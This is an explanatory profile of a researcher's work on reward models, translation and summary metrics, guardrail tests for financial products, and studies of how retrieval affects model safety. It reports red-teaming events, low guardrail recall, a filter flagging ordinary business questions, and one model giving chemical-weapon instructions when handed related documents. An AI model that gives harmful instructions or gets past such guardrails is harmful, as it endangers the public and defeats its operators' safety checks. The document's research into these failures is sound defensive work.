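In the first, he used a reward-model benchmark that contains pairs of translations. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher, so guessing would score 50%. The benchmark's creators had concluded that the harder pairs needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022, with the two best language models in the creators' results.

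| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric won on translations into Chinese and was about level with Aya on translations into German, but it lost on translations into English from both languages. Its 18-point loss to GPT-4o from Chinese to English is the largest gap in the table. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pairs for each direction, and with so few, a six-point lead could easily be luck. The experiment shows that the benchmark's creators had overlooked a tool that takes little compute and was competitive on half of the test, but it doesn't show that metrics are better than reward models.

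The second experiment tested language models as judges on *SEAHORSE*. Gehrmann gave several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human raters and asked them whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. The models' answers had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the raters' answers, compared with 0.59 for the specialized *SEAHORSE* metric.

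That metric had a large advantage because it was trained on thousands of ratings by the same group of people. The best language model agreed with the raters 73.9% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, so part of the metric's lead may come from having learned this group's habits. The comparison may also be uneven, because Gehrmann had to leave out the how-to articles, but the 0.59 is identical to the published result for the full test, which included them.

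He is cautious about the result and concludes that it remains unclear whether language-model judges have caught up with specialized metrics. He cites Huang and colleagues, who found in similar tests that language models could beat specialized metrics, and Bavaresco and colleagues, who found that the models' ratings of summaries agreed poorly with people's. All the models he tested are now more than a year old, so his results are weak evidence about the best judges available today. Whichever approach performs better, he advises testing any new scoring method on the benchmarks of both fields.

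#### What the fields could share, and why he would not merge them

Reward models are hard to test, and research on metrics might help. The surest test is to train a language model with the reward model and see how well the language model performs, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore usually check how often the reward model picks the answer that people preferred. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that results on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the trained language models.

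Gehrmann suggests that one reason may be calibration, meaning whether the size of a score is meaningful. Suppose a reward model gives a slightly better answer 0.99 and a slightly worse one 0.01. A benchmark that checks only the order marks this as correct, but training that uses the size of the gap would treat a small difference as a huge one. Metrics researchers have more experience with continuous scores and with testing how well those scores match human ratings. This explanation is reasonable, but neither of his experiments tests it.

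Although Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods, he opposes merging them, mainly because of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a reward model slightly favors long answers, for example, training against it produces a model that pads its answers. If developers also test with that reward model, the padding looks like progress. A separate metric without that flaw could reveal the problem. Gehrmann also fears that a merged field would settle on a few benchmarks and that developers would tune their models to those alone. A reward model also often has to apply one organization's rules about which requests to refuse, so a public benchmark may not be a fair test of it.

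His two recommendations are in tension. A separate metric is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the reward model, and if both fields adopt the same data and training methods, their tools will tend to make the same mistakes. He points out that developers already use metrics to generate training data for reward models, usually without much attention to which metrics they choose. Sharing tests and definitions seems safer than sharing training data, but he recommends better data for both fields without drawing this distinction.

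His argument also matters less where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, developers can reward a model for reaching the known solution. Gehrmann acknowledges that this kind of training has improved models' reasoning more generally and may become an alternative to reward models. But developers have no known answer to compare against when judging whether a summary is fair or a refusal is justified, so they still need people, or a model that predicts what people would say.

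## Bloomberg: testing AI safety in financial services

In March 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on both financial and general text. Gehrmann is the sixth of nine authors on the BloombergGPT paper. Later teams have often trained an existing general model further for finance, one of several approaches that *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes. That paper also presents a small model that detected breaches of financial rules better than general models many times its size. Because the task is narrow, this result is only weak evidence about whether a bank would gain from having its own finance model for writing or analysis.

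Gehrmann's more recent work at Bloomberg asks whether products that use language models are safe.

### Safety depends on the product

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (April 2025), Gehrmann and colleagues argue that testing a model by itself can reveal hazards, such as a tendency to repeat false information, but cannot show how risky the model is. A hazard is something that could lead to harm, such as a car running a red light. The risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and both depend on where and how people use the system. Measuring the risk therefore requires testing the finished product.

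For example, a wealth manager sells investment advice, so a chatbot that recommends a fund is doing roughly what the firm's clients pay for, although the rules on suitability still apply. A software company whose chatbot gives the same answer may be acting as a financial adviser without intending to. Developers of general chatbots often just add a disclaimer, which may not satisfy a financial regulator. A general standard can also be too strict. An analyst may need to ask whether a company has used child labor, and a filter for the general public might block the question.

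The paper's taxonomy is for three kinds of company: buy-side firms, such as hedge funds and pension funds, which invest money; sell-side firms, such as brokers and investment banks, which arrange trades; and technology vendors, which supply both with software. Gehrmann and colleagues drew on the rules these companies work under and on existing lists of AI risks to define 12 categories of unwanted content. Some of the categories, including offensive language, discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of personal information, would apply to almost any business.

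Others are more specific. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommendations to buy or sell, price predictions, and suggestions of brokers or trading partners. It would include the question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large US companies). "Financial services misconduct" includes insider information, market manipulation, bribery, and telling one client what another is doing, such as what a rival fund has been asking the same system. "Social media headline risk" covers topics such as weapons, drugs and self-harm, where an answer might break no financial rule but could badly damage the company's reputation.

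Two further categories, for jurisdiction-specific and product-specific risks, allow for local laws and rules on particular products. The definitions also have to take the whole conversation into account. For example, the answer that a certain company "is great at that" looks harmless on its own, but not if the user asked which accounting firm to use to avoid audits.

### Testing the guardrails

A guardrail is a separate filter that labels a system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether four free, general-purpose guardrails would also protect a financial product. The four were Nvidia's AEGIS, Google's ShieldGemma and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard.

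The test material came from four red-teaming events, in which people deliberately tried to make a system produce unwanted output. Gehrmann told SuperDataScience that organizers of such events put people in a room for a few hours and ask them to "play evil". Participants with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked several systems that answer financial questions using news and company filings. The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. Annotators judged 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

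The table shows precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. The team ran each guardrail with its default instructions and again with expanded instructions that described financial risks.

| Guardrail | Instructions | Precision, inputs | Recall, inputs | Recall, outputs | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
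| Llama Guard | default | 95% | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | default | 91% | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | default | 88% | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | default | 92% | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | expanded | 97% | 2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | expanded | 89% | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | expanded | 88% | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | expanded | 79% | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

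With default instructions, the guardrails were usually right when they flagged an input, but even the best missed 78% of the unsafe ones. With expanded instructions, Llama Guard 3 and AEGIS caught only slightly more unsafe inputs, and the share of ordinary questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The original Llama Guard caught even fewer unsafe inputs. ShieldGemma caught far more, including 73% of the questions about investment advice and similar topics, but it also flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. Every guardrail missed a question about how to keep a company's environmental and social failings out of a quarterly disclosure.

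The low recall is partly due to what the team chose to test. The guardrails' own risk lists left out several of Bloomberg's categories. Llama Guard 3's list did include specialized advice, which covers finance, but with default instructions it caught only 32% of the questions about investment advice and similar topics. The annotators also labeled 1,687 of the unsafe inputs as attempts to get around a system's restrictions. Meta offers a separate tool for those, but the team did not try it.

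Headline risk is a fairer test because it is close to what the guardrails were built to detect. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were lower on Bloomberg's headline-risk inputs than on their developers' own tests. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 0.94 to 0.34, ShieldGemma from 0.83 to 0.55, and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. Bloomberg's definition is somewhat broader and includes, for example, a question about who would win a cage match between two people. Gehrmann and colleagues looked at individual cases and concluded that the definition explained only a small part of the drop.

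All the data came from one company's red-teaming events, and the guardrails are now old. Some of the systems had built-in protections that blocked answers during the events, so the unsafe outputs in the test had already got past at least some defenses. The taxonomy also covers only risks that are visible in the content. It would not detect, for example, a case where many investment firms relied on the same model and its bias toward certain shares destabilized the market.

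### The cost of false alarms

ShieldGemma's precision with expanded instructions was as high as 79% only because more than half of the red-teaming inputs were unsafe. In normal use, almost every question is harmless. Suppose 100 of a million questions are malicious, the proportion Gehrmann and colleagues use in an example of their own. At the rates in the table, ShieldGemma would catch 35 of the 100 and wrongly block 32.8% of the 999,900 harmless questions, or about 328,000. That is roughly 9,400 wrongful blocks for each malicious question caught, and a precision of about 0.01%.

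Llama Guard 3 with default instructions would catch 22 and wrongly block about 2,000. A company might accept that, particularly if flagged questions went to a reviewer instead of being blocked. But the 0.2% in the table is one question out of 649, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even a guardrail that flagged none of the 649 could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 0.5%, or more than 4,000 wrongful blocks per million questions. A company with a busy product would need to test tens of thousands of ordinary questions to find out whether a guardrail was accurate enough.

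Gehrmann and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because no single filter is reliable. In the SuperDataScience interview, he describes putting one guardrail before the search for documents and another after the answer. A determined attacker will eventually get through, but may set off alarms first, and the company can then review the conversation or suspend the account. Some checks don't need a language model. In Technology Magazine (2026), Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, says that the company's domain-specific checks are often deterministic programs, which always give the same result for the same input. For example, a check can look for anything in a summary that is not in the original.

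A system can also be safe but useless. In his conference slides, Gehrmann gives the example of a user who asks for a company comparable to Rolex and gets the lyrics of "Despacito".

### Financial guardrails in 2026

Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that expanded instructions had failed because training had fixed what the guardrails classified as unsafe. They did not test this by training a guardrail on financial material, but Dou and colleagues did. Dou's team extracted prohibited behavior from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, used it to generate hundreds of thousands of training examples, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Financial experts then labeled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs for the test. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Its last row is calculated from the share of unsafe items in the test.

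| Detector | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 24 | 29 |
| PolyGuard | 52 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 36 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 79 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, the model behind FinGuard | 17 | 23 |
| FinGuard | 90 | 85 |
| Flagging everything | 84 | 47 |

The last row provides a baseline for the others. Because 73% of the questions were unsafe, a detector that flagged every question would score 84, which makes FinGuard's 90 less impressive. Its result on answers is much more impressive, because only 31% of those were unsafe. The low scores for general guardrails agree with Bloomberg's findings. The improvement from Qwen3-8B to FinGuard also supports the suspicion about training, because both models received the same instructions.

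However, the test covers only Chinese rules, and its questions came from the same process as the training data. Dou and colleagues also do not report how often FinGuard flags ordinary business questions, and such false alarms were the main problem with ShieldGemma. In a further experiment, they adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from new sources, and its F1 rose from 68 to 94. But all 100 test questions were unsafe, so the experiment could not detect false alarms.

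### Does retrieval make models less safe?

Many of these products use RAG, in which the language model answers using documents retrieved by a search. Developers like RAG because a model with a source is less likely to invent facts. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, examined whether RAG also affects how likely a model is to answer harmful questions. Bang An did the work as an intern at Bloomberg, where Shiyue Zhang and Mark Dredze were researchers. Gehrmann is not an author, but he presented the study in several interviews, including TWIML AI's *RAG Risks* (2025).

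The researchers asked eleven language models harmful questions, first without and then with Wikipedia documents. The models were generally less safe with the documents. Llama-3-8B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The documents were mostly harmless, and even a safe model with safe documents could produce an unsafe answer. Existing automated red-teaming methods worked less well on RAG systems than on plain models, so An and colleagues called for new ones.

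In the SuperDataScience interview, Gehrmann suggests that longer inputs make a model's safety training more likely to lose its effect. An and colleagues also considered another explanation, that harmless documents on a related subject might lead a model to draw on dangerous information from its training.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested these explanations separately in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were safest with the random documents, partly because they often replied that the documents did not contain the information. If length alone were the cause, the random documents should have made the models less safe.

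All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41% with a document containing the answer. Ministral-3-8B went from 26% to 91%. Documents that were only related to the topic had little effect on most models, but they made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe. In one case, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but when it was given related ones, its response said that they did not contain the answer and then gave instructions anyway.

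So the more surprising part of the 2025 finding, that harmless documents can make a model less safe, held clearly for only one of these five models. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Indira Saravanan and Fraser took all their answers from Wikipedia, where an ordinary article on a weapon can be harmless as an encyclopedia entry and still answer a dangerous question. Some documents counted as safe in the 2025 study may have been like this. Neither study shows how today's largest models behave, since the later one left out commercial models to avoid breaking their terms of service.

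### Who should make a system safe?

Gehrmann told SuperDataScience that RAG is "absolutely necessary" for answering questions from current data, but summed up the study by saying that RAG is "not necessarily safer". He separates honesty from harmlessness. A link to a source lets a user check where a share price came from, but it does not stop the system from explaining how to hide money from the tax authorities.

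Gehrmann's rule that whoever builds a product must test it also applies to RAG, because danger can come from the documents, the model or the user, and the model's developer controls only the model. The 2026 results support him: of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when given documents containing the answer. A company that relied on the test without documents could therefore have chosen badly.

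There is also a strong case for model developers to do safety work. An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without RAG were likely to be the safest with it, and in the 2026 study Phi-4 was the safest model both with and without documents. A developer can fix a weakness once for every product that uses the model, whereas a small company may have neither the staff for red-teaming nor any way to retrain a model it rents. Testing by each company also does little to stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because they can look for the product with the weakest protection.

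Gehrmann accepts much of this. He said in the interview that safer models are harder to break with RAG, and he advises companies to start from general risk frameworks and adapt them. But he objects to treating the developer's work as sufficient. His objection is well supported for financial rules, because general guardrails did badly on them in Bloomberg's test. It is less clear how much a company's own testing adds for dangers such as weapons, which are much the same in every product.

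The financial-services paper and the SuperDataScience interview are about misuse and rule-breaking in ordinary products, and neither gives Gehrmann's view on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the paper, Gehrmann and his colleagues cite the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who urge governments to be cautious about regulating what bots say and prefer targeted rules for particular settings to blanket laws. The Bloomberg team says this fits its own approach of judging each system in context. That statement is about computer-generated speech and was written jointly by twelve people, so it does not show what Gehrmann thinks about regulating the most powerful models.
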